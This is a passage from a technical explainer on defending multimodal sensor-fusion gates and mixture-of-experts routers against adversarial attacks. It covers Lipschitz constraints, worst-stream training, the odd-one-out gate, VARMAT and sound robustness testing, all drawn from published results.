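The drawback is that only the largest singular value has to equal 1. A signal that each layer halves shrinks to a thousandth of its size after ten layers, and the gradients that train the network shrink with it. *Orthogonal* layers avoid this by bringing all the singular values to 1, so that a square layer rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. One method repeatedly replaces a matrix $M$ with

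$$\tfrac32M-\tfrac12MM^\top M.$$

Each step changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $\tfrac32\sigma-\tfrac12\sigma^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

A *gradient penalty* instead adds a term to the training loss that grows with the network's slope at the training examples. Like the entropy penalty, it guarantees nothing about other inputs. The second method of Abdeen and colleagues comes closer to a guarantee by penalizing each matrix directly, but it checks the matrix only in randomly selected directions, so the bound holds with high probability. After training with either method, an engineer can multiply the spectral norms of the layers to get a valid bound, even if training didn't enforce one.

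The choice of method matters a great deal in practice. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained networks to play the video game Pong and then altered the images the networks received. The table gives the average margin of victory, at most 21 goals, and the smallest attack they found that made the network lose. The measured constant comes from a search for inputs where the network's output changes fastest, so the true constant lies between it and the certified bound.

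| Network | Certified bound | Measured constant | Normal margin | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | not tested |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

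Sandwich layers constrain two matrices and the activation between them as a unit, so a single matrix can have a gain above 1 as long as the whole unit doesn't. A network of these layers with a Lipschitz bound of 10 played almost as well as the unconstrained network and withstood attacks at least ten times as large. A network with the same bound but spectral normalisation never learned to win. Its measured Lipschitz constant was 2.78, which suggests that spectral normalisation left most of the permitted sensitivity unused.

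### Constrained detectors under attack

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an object detector called SSD, mostly from orthogonal layers. It also tested a scaled version that multiplies the layers' outputs by fixed factors, which allows a larger Lipschitz constant. Neither version was trained on attacks. The table gives mean average precision on everyday photographs (Pascal VOC), street scenes (KITTI) and simulated views of runways from aircraft (LARD). A vanishing attack tries to make the detector miss objects. The last column gives the lowest score under any attack tested, with six attacks for Pascal VOC and KITTI and four for LARD.

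| Images and attack size | Detector | Clean | Vanishing attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | Standard SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| | Scaled LipSSD | 65.1 | 19.5 | 7.0 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 16.6 |
| KITTI, 1 | Standard SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 20.9 |
| | Scaled LipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| LARD, 1 | Standard SSD | 95.1 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| | Scaled LipSSD | 95.4 | 24.4 | 15.4 |
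| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |

On KITTI's street scenes, the constraint lowered clean precision by three points and more than tripled the worst score under attack. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 kinds of object to KITTI's three, it reduced clean precision by 22 points. Constrained networks cannot start from pretrained weights, which may explain part of that loss. Training also took about twice as long, though the finished detector runs at normal speed.

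The designer can choose a point between these extremes by setting the temperature $\tau$ in the training loss, $\frac1\tau\mathrm{CE}(\tau f(x),y)$, where CE is the usual classification loss. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can produce only small gaps between its scores. A large $\tau$ magnifies those gaps, so thin margins are enough for a low loss and training can focus on classifying more examples correctly. A small $\tau$ favors wider margins, which make the detector more robust but less accurate.

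The constraint also combines well with training on attacks. At an attack size of 5 on Pascal VOC, the scaled detector without this training scored 0.7 under its worst attack. A standard detector trained on two kinds of attack scored 15.1 under its worst, and the scaled detector with the same training scored 13.2. But the trained scaled detector did better than the trained standard one on all four kinds of attack that the training had not included. Under one of these, which makes the detector mislabel objects, it scored 53.7, compared with 38.4 for the standard detector.

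These results come from particular attacks, and Lébé and colleagues give no certified radius. They left the part that draws the boxes unconstrained, and the later steps that match and discard boxes are difficult to certify. They also avoided transformers because constraining self-attention is still an open problem. This is a serious obstacle for systems that use attention to fuse their streams.

### Adaptivity requires some sensitivity

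If a gate can drop a failed sensor, its weights cannot change arbitrarily slowly as its input changes. Suppose the camera's weight has to fall by 0.6, about as much as it fell when glare struck, between a healthy input and a failed one 10 units away. Over ten steps of length 1 along the straight line between them, the weight falls by an average of 0.06 per step, so at least one step must lower it by 0.06 or more.

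The argument doesn't depend on how the gate works. For a fall of $\Delta$ over a distance $D$, the constant must satisfy

$$L\ge\frac{\Delta}{D}.$$

Somewhere on the path, an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the weight by 0.06. An attacker with a budget of 10 can present the failed input itself and move the weight by the full 0.6.

*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) derives the same inequality for a network that has to recognise faults. If the network's features for healthy and faulty inputs must differ by at least 0.5, and a fault changes the input by only 0.1, the network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 5.

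The constraint still helps, because it spreads the fall in the camera's weight over the whole distance. An unconstrained gate may drop that weight by 0.6 in a single step, whereas a constant of 0.06 limits an attacker with a budget of 1 to a change of 0.06. If the constant is too low, however, the gate can't reduce a failed sensor's weight enough. At 0.03, a blinded camera's weight could fall only from 0.67 to 0.37.

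Barbara and colleagues saw both effects in a second task, swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it. The best controller reverses its push abruptly at certain positions. Limiting the controller's Lipschitz constant to 4 hardly affected its normal performance, and it kept the pendulum upright under an attack that defeated the unconstrained controller. A limit of 3 made performance worse.

A gate with an uneven slope can be safer than one with an even slope. For example, a gate might keep the weight constant over the first 4 units of the path, lower it by 0.6 over the next 2, and keep it level after that. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.3, five times the minimum, yet an attacker who starts from the healthy input with a budget below 4 can't change the weight along this path. The constant is the gate's steepest slope, even if no ordinary input comes near the point where it occurs. The drawback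 of such a gate is that healthy inputs vary, and some will lie closer to the steep part than others.

### Small changes, patches and spoofing

The protection this leaves depends on whether the faults the gate must detect are larger than the attacks it must resist. Suppose a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has all 270,000 brightness values at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the camera fails and sends a black image, the input moves by 260. A gate with a Lipschitz constant of 0.0023 could lower the camera's weight by 0.6 over that distance. An attack of size 3, as in the Pascal VOC test, would then move the weight by at most 0.007.

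A patch of 50 by 50 pixels can move the same image by up to 43, and so could move the weight by up to 0.1. But if the gate must also lower the weight by 0.6 when a dark smear of mud covers an area of that size, its constant has to be at least 0.014. At that constant, an attack of size 3 could still move the weight by only 0.04, but an attacker who prints a dark patch of the same shape as the smear lowers the weight by the full 0.6.

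The attacks in the LipSSD tests were far smaller than this. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which moves the input by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. An attack of size 1 cannot fully change a single pixel, and one of size 3 can fully change three. However, someone who dazzles a camera or replaces most of a lidar's points can move the input as far as any natural fault does, so a Lipschitz constraint that lets the gate respond to the fault also lets it respond to the attack.

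For large attacks, a cap gives a better bound than a Lipschitz gate. With three streams, a cap of 0.5 limits the total movement of the weights to 1, whatever the input. A gate with a Lipschitz constant of 2 limits it to $3.46\|\delta\|$, which is smaller when $\|\delta\|$ is below 0.29.

Capping the weights can break the gate's Lipschitz bound, depending on how a capped stream's excess is shared out. Multiplying the uncapped weights to absorb the excess can turn a total weight change of 0.02 into 0.5, as an earlier example showed, which would break the bound. Adding the same amount to every uncapped weight preserves the bound, because it moves the weights to the nearest permitted point, which never increases the Euclidean distance between two sets of weights. Mixing with equal weights also preserves the bound.

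### Smooth gates can still be wrong

A Lipschitz constraint on the gate keeps the weights under attack close to the weights on the clean input, which is useful only if the clean weights were right. For example, a gate that always gives the radar 0.9 of the weight has a Lipschitz constant of zero. No attack can change its weights, but the radar still gets 0.9 of the weight when it has failed.

The constraint also does not limit the input values that the gate weights. In an earlier example, a false margin of −20 flipped the decision even though the weights were fixed, which is as smooth as a gate can be.

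The size of the content can also affect the gate. Many gates compute a score as the dot product of a feature vector and a learned vector, so an attacker can raise the score by making the feature vector longer. *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for mixtures of experts that avoids this by multiplying the cosine of the angle between the two vectors by a factor that depends on the feature vector's length but stays between fixed limits.

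A tiny change to very short feature vectors can still reverse the sign of the router's score, because the factor never falls to zero. Normalisation had the same weakness with the camera in the dark.

Other work on routers aims at stable choices. *Spectral Manifold Regularization for Stable and Modular Routing in Deep MoE Architectures* (2026) penalizes the router's spectral norm during training, as an alternative to an earlier method that froze the router and so gave up its adaptivity. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) gives a certified radius for the router's choice. If the router's weights have a Lipschitz constant $L$ and the chosen experts lead the others by $g$, the choice stays the same for any input change smaller than

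$$\frac{g}{2\rho L}.$$

The factor $\rho$ is below 1 because the design averages the weights of related experts, which damps any change in them. For an ordinary gate, $\rho=1$. On the clear day, the camera's weight exceeds the lidar's by 0.42, so with a gate constant of 2 the camera keeps the largest weight for any change in the gate's input below 0.105.

No published experiment appears to test a Lipschitz-constrained fusion gate against an attack on one stream. The closest work, *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* (Altinses and Schwung, 2025), fuses camera images with readings from industrial robots. It weights each stream by how well its features match those of the other streams, and proves that the fused output has a Lipschitz constant of at most $4M^2R^2$, where $M$ is the largest spectral norm in the gate and $R$ is the greatest length of any stream's features. With $M=1$, the bound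 is 4 when $R=1$ and 400 when $R=10$, so the guarantee also depends on limiting the length of the features.

They therefore normalised both the matrices and the features that determine the weights. In simulations of a welding robot, adding or concatenating the features gave Lipschitz constants more than ten times as high as their method. These constants were estimated from gradients at randomly sampled inputs, which could miss steeper places. The experiments measured how accurately the system reconstructed its inputs.

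In their 2026 work, Altinses and Schwung tried to get around the conflict between sensitivity and stability by dividing the task. A sensitive detector decides whether a fault has occurred, and a much smoother corrector repairs the features if it has. They estimated a constant above 2 for the detector and about 0.01 for the corrector. (A map with a constant of 0.01 everywhere would also erase most of the differences between healthy inputs, so the second figure probably doesn't describe all inputs.)

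The detector identified 84% of sensor failures and 86% of camera failures, with almost no false alarms. But all the faults were random, whereas an attacker would target the detector, since the system skips the correction whenever the detector classifies the input as clean.

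## How is a gate trained to withstand an attack on one stream?

A cap or a Lipschitz constraint limits the gate's weights regardless of what the gate has learned. Robust gate training changes what the gate learns by attacking one stream at a time during training. It doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that the trainer didn't try.

### Training on the worst stream

The basic objective comes from work on random noise. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, corrupt each stream in turn, compute the loss each time, and train the model on the largest:

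$$\mathcal L_{\text{worst}}=\max_i\;\mathcal L\big(f(x_i+\epsilon_i,\;x_{-i}),\,y\big).$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in stream $i$. Using the maximum over the streams instead of the average prevents a model's strong robustness to lidar noise from offsetting weak robustness to camera noise.

A linear model with two streams shows the difference. Each stream carries private information, and both carry a shared part. For instance, only the camera records colour and only the lidar measures depth, but both detect that an object is there. The correct output is a weighted sum of the three parts, with weight vectors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the private parts and $\beta_3$ for the shared part. On clean data, the model can take the shared part from the two streams in any proportion without making an error, so the ordinary training loss is the same for every split.

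The split matters once there is noise. Let stream 1 supply a fraction $t$ of the shared part, and let independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affect every input of one stream. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\big(\|\beta_1\|^2+t^2\|\beta_3\|^2\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\sigma^2\big(\|\beta_2\|^2+(1-t)^2\|\beta_3\|^2\big),$$

depending on whether the noise is in stream 1 or stream 2.

Suppose the squared norms of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are 1, 2 and 4, and $\sigma^2=1$. Splitting the shared part equally between the streams gives errors of 2 and 3. Stream 2 has the larger private part, so the model should take more of the shared part from stream 1. Taking 0.625 from stream 1 and 0.375 from stream 2 makes both errors 2.56, and no other split has a lower maximum.

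Training with noise in both streams at once would instead select the equal split, because the two errors then add up and their sum is smallest at that split (5, compared with 5.13 for the better split).

Private information limits what any such training can achieve. If $\beta_2$ had a squared norm of 6, the best choice would be to read the shared part entirely from stream 1, and the worst error would still be 6. The model could lower that error only by losing accuracy on clean data, because stream 1 can't replace the information that only stream 2 provides.

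Kim and Ghosh tested the objective on a detector that averages camera and lidar features to find cars in the KITTI street scenes. The noise had a standard deviation of 191 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Training alternated between clean and noisy batches. The table gives average precision for three-dimensional detection at the easiest of KITTI's three difficulty levels.

| Training | Clean | Lower score with one noisy stream | Gap between the two streams |
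|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.4 | 47.4 | 26.7 |
| Noise in both streams at once | 76.0 | 61.5 | 14.5 |
| Noise in the worst single stream | 76.3 | 71.7 | 3.7 |

The result matches the linear model, but not in every case. At the moderate level, worst-stream training raised the lower score from 41.8 to 62.1 and reduced the clean score from 72.7 to 67.1. With a different fusion layer, which learns how to mix the two sets of features, training with noise in both streams scored higher on easy cars, at 74.2 compared with 68.2.

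### Why noise is a poor substitute for an attack

Most random changes to an input hardly affect the output. If a linear score depends on $n$ inputs, random noise typically moves it about $1/\sqrt n$ times as far as an attack of the same length in the worst direction. For the earlier image with 270,000 brightness values, the attack is about 520 times as effective, so a detector that withstands very heavy noise may still fail under an attack too faint to see.

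To defend against attacks, the trainer replaces the noise in each stream with the worst change of a permitted size and again takes the maximum over the streams. Kim and Ghosh analyse this version only in theory, for a linear classifier in which the attacker can change every input by up to $\epsilon$. The worst such change lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the attacked stream.

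Suppose those sums are 1 and 2 for the private parts and 4 for the shared part. The best split assigns 2.5 of the shared weight to stream 1 and 1.5 to stream 2, so an attack on either stream lowers the score by $3.5\epsilon$. An attack on both lowers it by $7\epsilon$ however the model splits the shared part. Kim and Ghosh conclude that training on joint attacks can be just as good in a balanced case like this one. But nothing in joint training favors the best split over one that reads everything shared from stream 2, where an attack on stream 2 alone lowers the score by $6\epsilon$.

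In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained camera-lidar detectors on attacks against one sensor and found that this usually made them less robust to attacks on the other. When they attacked the whole image during training, an early-fusion detector's precision on clean Waymo driving data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and the detector became less robust even to most image attacks. Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided some of this damage but improved robustness only slightly. These detectors had only two streams and no gate that could exclude one.

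### The odd-one-out gate

Yang and colleagues, whose 2021 study supplied the definition of a single-stream attack, built a gate to exclude the attacked stream. They started from a fusion system that already worked on clean data, froze its encoders, and added an *odd-one-out network*. This network takes the features of all $k$ streams as input and produces $k+1$ probabilities. Each of the first $k$ is the probability that a particular stream is inconsistent with the rest, and the last is the probability that all of them are clean.

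These probabilities control $k+1$ small fusion networks. Each of the first $k$ omits one stream, and the last uses everything. The fused output is

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k}o_i\,e_i(v_{-i})+o_{\text{clean}}\,e_{\text{all}}(v),$$

where $o_i$ is the probability that stream $i$ is the odd one out, $e_i$ is the fusion network that omits it, and $v_{-i}$ is the features of the other streams.

Suppose an attacker has altered the camera image in a three-stream system, and the odd-one-out network assigns 0.90 to the camera, 0.02 to each of the other two streams and 0.06 to "all clean". The fusion network that excludes the camera's features then gets a weight of 0.90. Those features can reach the output only through the other three fusion networks, which share the remaining 0.10. For the camera, $1-o_i$ therefore acts roughly like a fusion weight. The attacker wants to raise it, either by making the camera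 look consistent or by making another stream look inconsistent. The second option is worse for the defender, because the system then discards a clean stream and keeps the corrupted one.

In each training step, the trainer does the following:

1. Run a clean batch through the system. Add a penalty if the odd-one-out network fails to answer "all clean", and another if the final prediction is wrong.
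2. Attack one stream, using gradients through the whole system, including the odd-one-out network and the fusion networks.
3. Add a penalty if the odd-one-out network fails to name that stream, and another if the final prediction is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other stream, then update the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers on the total.

Training needs no extra labels, because the attacked stream is already known. Kim and Ghosh use the maximum of the losses for the different streams. This objective adds the losses instead, so training may still leave one stream weaker than the rest.

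Freezing the encoders reduces the computation needed for training, though how much depends on the system. In one of the object detectors, training updated 6.8 million of about 208 million parameters. In the action-recognition system, the fusion layers were larger than the encoders, and training updated 57.9 million of about 89 million parameters.

### How well it worked

The hardest of the three test tasks used EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person kitchen videos. The system had to name each action by choosing one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, and its three streams were pictures, motion between frames, and sound. In the KITTI task, it had to find road users from a camera image, a lidar depth map, and a depth map estimated from a pair of cameras.

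Every system in the tables was tested against a ten-step attack that used gradients through the complete model. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained an ordinary gate on single-stream attacks. The oracle is a model that uses only the two clean streams, which assumes the attacked stream is known.

The first table gives the percentage of EPIC-Kitchens actions that each system named correctly.

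| Fusion | Clean | Pictures attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, undefended | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Equal weights, undefended | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary gate, trained on attacks | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Odd-one-out gate | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Oracle | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

The second gives average precision for cars in KITTI at medium difficulty.

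| Fusion | Clean | Camera attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, undefended | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Equal weights, undefended | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary gate, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out gate | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Oracle | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Having two clean streams out of three barely protected the undefended systems. When the camera was under attack, the odd-one-out gate closed 93% of the gap between undefended concatenation and the oracle, compared with 56% for the ordinary gate. The drop in clean precision from 93.5 to 90.6 may be due to chance. Over three splits of the validation data, the averages were 92.8 and 91.3, a difference smaller than the variation between splits.

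Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer succeeded under noise but did badly under attack, even after training on attacks. With the camera attacked, it scored 4.0, lower than either undefended system.

Unlike the ordinary gate, the odd-one-out gate has fusion networks that leave a stream out entirely, and it learns from labels that identify the attacked stream. A control experiment by Yang and colleagues helps separate the effects of these two differences. When they replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one, car precision under the camera attack fell from 85.1 to 17.9. This suggests that networks that can omit a stream help little unless the system can select the right network to use.

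The same control produced a different result on CMU-MOSI, where the system judges from text, video and sound whether a film review is positive. With the sound attacked, accuracy was 56.9% for undefended concatenation, 73.2% for the odd-one-out gate and 74.5% for the random control. With the text attacked, the figures were 39.5%, 66.1% and 63.0%. Most of the improvement on this task must therefore have come from something other than identifying the attacked stream, probably training the fusion layers on attacks.

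### When the streams have little in common

On KITTI, the odd-one-out network correctly recognised clean inputs 96.2% of the time and named the attacked stream at least 93.5% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens, it recognised only 66.8% of clean inputs and named the attacked stream in 73.4% to 88.6% of cases. (Guessing would give 25%.)

The difference probably reflects how much the streams overlap. Each KITTI stream alone gives a car precision of at least 87.0, so the three nearly always agree. On EPIC-Kitchens, a single stream identifies at most 19.0% of actions, compared with 30.2% for all three together. The sound of running water and a picture of a pan may both be correct but have little in common, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary difference between streams.

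The detector raised a false alarm on a third of clean inputs, but the system's clean accuracy was still slightly higher than before. Dropping a stream needlessly does little harm because two streams still identify 21.9% to 25.6% of actions, and the network often spreads its probability over several answers. However, the detector would raise too many false alarms to be useful as a warning to a driver or a security team.

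The network worked better with each stream's original features as input than with each stream's predictions, even though the predictions share a common format. Under the camera attack, car precision was 85.1 with the features and 77.6 with bounding boxes and confidence scores. The features presumably contain context that is missing from the predictions.

The method also needs at least three streams, because a disagreement between two streams does not show which one is wrong. A two-stream version could still learn to recognise the traces that a particular attack leaves in the features, but a different attack would leave different traces.

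Three streams don't always come from independent sources. KITTI's stereo depth map is computed from camera images, but the attack on the camera stream doesn't change that map. Someone who altered the scene in front of the car could corrupt both the camera stream and the depth map, which together might outweigh the lidar. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on the physical scene and on several streams at once to future work.

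### VARMAT: measuring which stream is weakest

Some streams can be much easier to attack successfully than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measure this difference during training and use it to guide their defense, VARMAT. They train a whole transformer with no separate gate, but a trainer could add the same objective to a gated system.

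The attacks change the features $x_m$ of each stream $m$ after encoding, and the permitted change is proportional to the features' length. For a small attack, the increase in the loss is roughly the slope of the loss multiplied by the size of the change. The vulnerability of a stream is therefore

$$u_m=\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal L\|\,\|x_m\|.$$

Suppose two streams each have a feature vector of length 2, and their gradients have lengths 3 and 1, so their vulnerabilities are 6 and 2. An attacker has a total budget of 0.1 of the feature length. Dividing it equally raises the loss by about $0.05\times6+0.05\times2=0.40$. Dividing it three to one, in proportion to vulnerability, raises the loss by about 0.50. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use this idea to build stronger attacks for testing.

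For training, they keep an equal division and add a penalty on the gradients:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal L(f_\theta(x),y)\|\Big].$$

The first term is the loss under an attack $\delta$ on the features, which is usually computed with a single gradient step to save time. The second term penalizes a steep loss around the clean input, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. A vulnerable stream tends to have a large gradient, so it contributes more to the penalty.

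The penalty is meant to balance the streams, but it doesn't strictly favour balance, because gradient lengths of 3 and 1 give the same penalty as 2 and 2. Penalizing only the most vulnerable stream in each round of training gave lower accuracy with all four training methods that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried, although it might seem to match the worst-stream objective better. Attacking only the stream that was most vulnerable at the start also did worse than VARMAT, and with three of the four methods it did worse than ordinary adversarial training. Hardening one stream appears to leave the others exposed, as Wang and colleagues found with cameras and lidars.

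The table compares ordinary adversarial training with VARMAT for one of the four training methods, FGSM-EP. The attack is the strongest one tested, with ten steps and a budget of 0.5 divided in favour of vulnerable streams. In the percentages under attack, an example counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

| Task | Undefended, attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked | VARMAT: clean | VARMAT: attacked |
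|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (CMU-MOSEI) | 0.0 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 78.1 | 65.0 |
| Humour (UR-FUNNY) | 3.8 | 64.3 | 47.7 | 62.8 | 54.5 |
| Digits from image and sound (AVMNIST) | 0.0 | 67.7 | 0.1 | 62.2 | 8.5 |

VARMAT improved accuracy under this attack with every training method on every task, but the gains ranged from 0.5 to 22.2 points. Accuracy on the digit task was still poor even with VARMAT. The training attacks had a budget of only 0.01, so the tests at 0.2 and 0.5 show that the benefit extends to attacks much stronger than those used in training.

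Most of these attacks change all the streams at once. In a separate test on CMU-MOSEI that attacked one stream at a time, VARMAT improved robustness most for the most vulnerable streams and roughly preserved it for the others. Of VARMAT's results, this one is the closest to the threat a fusion gate faces.

Training can also lower the penalty without lowering $u_m$. Doubling an encoder's features and halving the next layer's weights, the rescaling described earlier, halves the gradient but leaves the predictions and $u_m$ unchanged. Penalizing $u_m$ directly would prevent this, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that it made training overfit to the attack. With one training method, the model trained with a penalty on $u_m$ had 72.8% accuracy under a feature attack, compared with 65.6% for VARMAT. When the attack changed the raw inputs instead, its accuracy was 2.8%, compared with 53.7% for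 VARMAT.

### What a sound test requires

A test must use an attack designed with knowledge of the gate, because other attacks can make a trained gate look almost invulnerable, as results on EPIC-Kitchens show. The next table gives the percentage of verbs classified correctly when the picture stream is attacked. A transfer attack targets a separate classifier that uses only the pictures, and a feature attack changes the picture features after encoding.

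| Fusion | Transfer attack | Adaptive attack | Feature attack | Attack towards a random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, undefended | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Ordinary gate, trained on attacks | 56.9 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| Odd-one-out gate | 58.0 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 45.1 |

The two trained gates appear equally good under the transfer attack, but the *adaptive attack*, which uses gradients through the gate, more than halves the ordinary gate's accuracy. The transfer attack did not reveal this weakness, even though it reduced the accuracy of concatenation, the undefended system, to 1.3%. An attack that defeats an undefended system may therefore still be too weak to test a defended one.

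Having gradients through the gate doesn't guarantee that they are useful. If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the attacked stream, the softmax is nearly flat, and a small step reveals almost nothing about how to lower that probability. The tester can get around this by aiming partly at the scores that enter the softmax. One suitable objective for an attack on stream $i$ is

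$$\mathcal L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\mu\,(s_{\text{clean}}-s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the score for naming the attacked stream, $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score for "all clean", and $\mu$ sets how much the attack concentrates on deceiving the gate. A thorough test would try several values of $\mu$, and would also replace $s_{\text{clean}}$ with the score for blaming each of the other streams.

The main attack takes only ten gradient steps to search hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the last column of the table suggests that it missed some pixel changes that would have caused errors. An attack that pushes the system towards a randomly chosen label is more restricted, yet it left the odd-one-out gate with 45.1% of verbs correct, compared with 48.0% under the main attack, which is meant to find the worst case. The gate's clean accuracy was also 0.7 points lower in the random-label test, but that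 accounts for only part of the 2.9-point difference. More steps and several random starting points would give a more reliable figure.

Results can also be checked against clean accuracy, which accuracy under a worst-case attack can't exceed because the attacker can always leave the input alone. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a whole system on attacks. On CMU-MOSI, it scored 61.2% on clean inputs and 74.4% with the sound attacked, so the second figure can't be its true robustness. VARMAT's measure rules out such results by requiring a correct answer both with and without the attack.

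Testers should also increase the attack size until the attacker can replace the stream completely. An undefended system should then fail almost every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. With a good gate, accuracy should level off near the oracle's, because a stream the gate has excluded can do no further harm. Yang and colleagues report only one attack size for each stream, so we can't tell from their results whether accuracy levels off or collapses under slightly larger attacks.

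The most demanding requirement is to test with attacks unlike those used in training. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) cites several studies in which adversarial training overfitted to particular attack methods and settings. Wang and colleagues saw this with camera attacks. They compared detectors trained on changes to the whole image with detectors trained on changes inside the outlines of cars. The detectors trained on whole-image changes were much less robust to changes inside the outlines, and barely more robust to changes to the whole image.

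*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) meets part of this requirement by using several kinds of gradient attack. Attacks that don't use gradients cover more of it. Zhou and colleagues include an attack that simulates a lens in front of the camera, magnifying or shrinking part of the view. This changes the image far more than a limit of 8/256 of the brightness range would allow. None of the trained gates described here has been exposed to such an attack.

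Replacing one stream with a genuine recording from another scene would be a particularly informative test of an odd-one-out gate. The recording contains no traces of a gradient search, so the gate can reject it only by detecting that it doesn't match the other streams. If a gate withstands gradient attacks but accepts the substituted recording, it has learned to recognise the attack method instead of comparing its inputs.

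## Is it enough to make the gate robust and leave the rest alone?

The odd-one-out gate withstood most single-stream attacks even though its designers froze the encoders and never trained them on attacks. It could do so because two of its three encoders still received clean inputs. A robust gate alone has achieved much less in a mixture of experts, where the router and all the experts read the same input.

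### When every expert sees the attack

An attack on an image reaches every expert as well as the router, so even the best possible router can only choose among outputs the attack has already damaged.

A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms. Suppose an attack leaves three experts with margins of −1, −2 and −5 for the correct class over the same rival. Whatever softmax weights the gate chooses, the fused margin is negative and no better than −1. If the attack could reach only one of three sensors, the margins might instead be 4, 4 and −5. A gate that gave the attacked sensor's expert a tenth of the weight would then produce a fused margin of 3.1.

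Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) give an example of the first case in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*. They combined two networks that label every pixel of a road scene, one trained on city streets and the other on highways, and used a learned gate to weight their outputs. They trained neither the gate nor the experts on attacks. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 100 is perfect. Under a ten-step attack, the best gated version fell from 44.26 to 2.78, and a plain average of the two experts fell from 34.23 to 1.28. The gated version still scored higher than the average, but each expert alone scored 1.10 or less under attack, so the gate had little accurate output to use.

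A further difficulty is that many mixtures are *sparse*, meaning the router runs only one or two experts for each input to save computing. Puigcerver and colleagues point out that such a network isn't a continuous function of its input. A tiny change in the input can switch the expert and change the whole output, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

Sparse routing can also help. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) compares sparse and dense models mathematically under random noise. The sparse model can have the lower error if the router still picks the right expert. But if the noise makes the router pick the wrong one, the dense model may do better, because the sparse model then depends entirely on an expert specialized for other inputs.

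### Training only the routers

In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much robust routing can achieve by itself. They split the channels (feature maps computed in parallel) in each layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, into two experts. A small router in each layer picks one expert for each image, so the chosen experts form a path through the network that uses half the channels.

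They first trained this network on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then froze everything except the routers and trained those on attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images the network classified correctly, rose from 0% to 37.64%. But an ordinary network no bigger than a single path reached 47.68% when they trained all of it on attacks.

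Steady routing probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Chen and colleagues also selected one fixed path for its resistance to attacks and used it for every image, which gave 20.04%. A fixed path has no routing to disturb, so this gain must come from finding more robust channels. The trained routers may also have found more robust channels for each image.

Chen and colleagues then checked, for each of 10,000 attacked test images, whether every router had kept its original choice and whether the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage of images in each group. The second row was calculated by subtraction from the overall accuracy of 37.64%.

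| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every router kept its choice | 31.74 | 44.53 |
| At least one router changed its choice | 5.90 | 17.83 |

The routing stayed the same for 76.27% of the images, yet the network got more than half of those wrong. Even if the routing had stayed the same for every image, and the network had been as accurate on the rest as on those, its overall accuracy would have risen only to 41.6%, six points below the small ordinary network.

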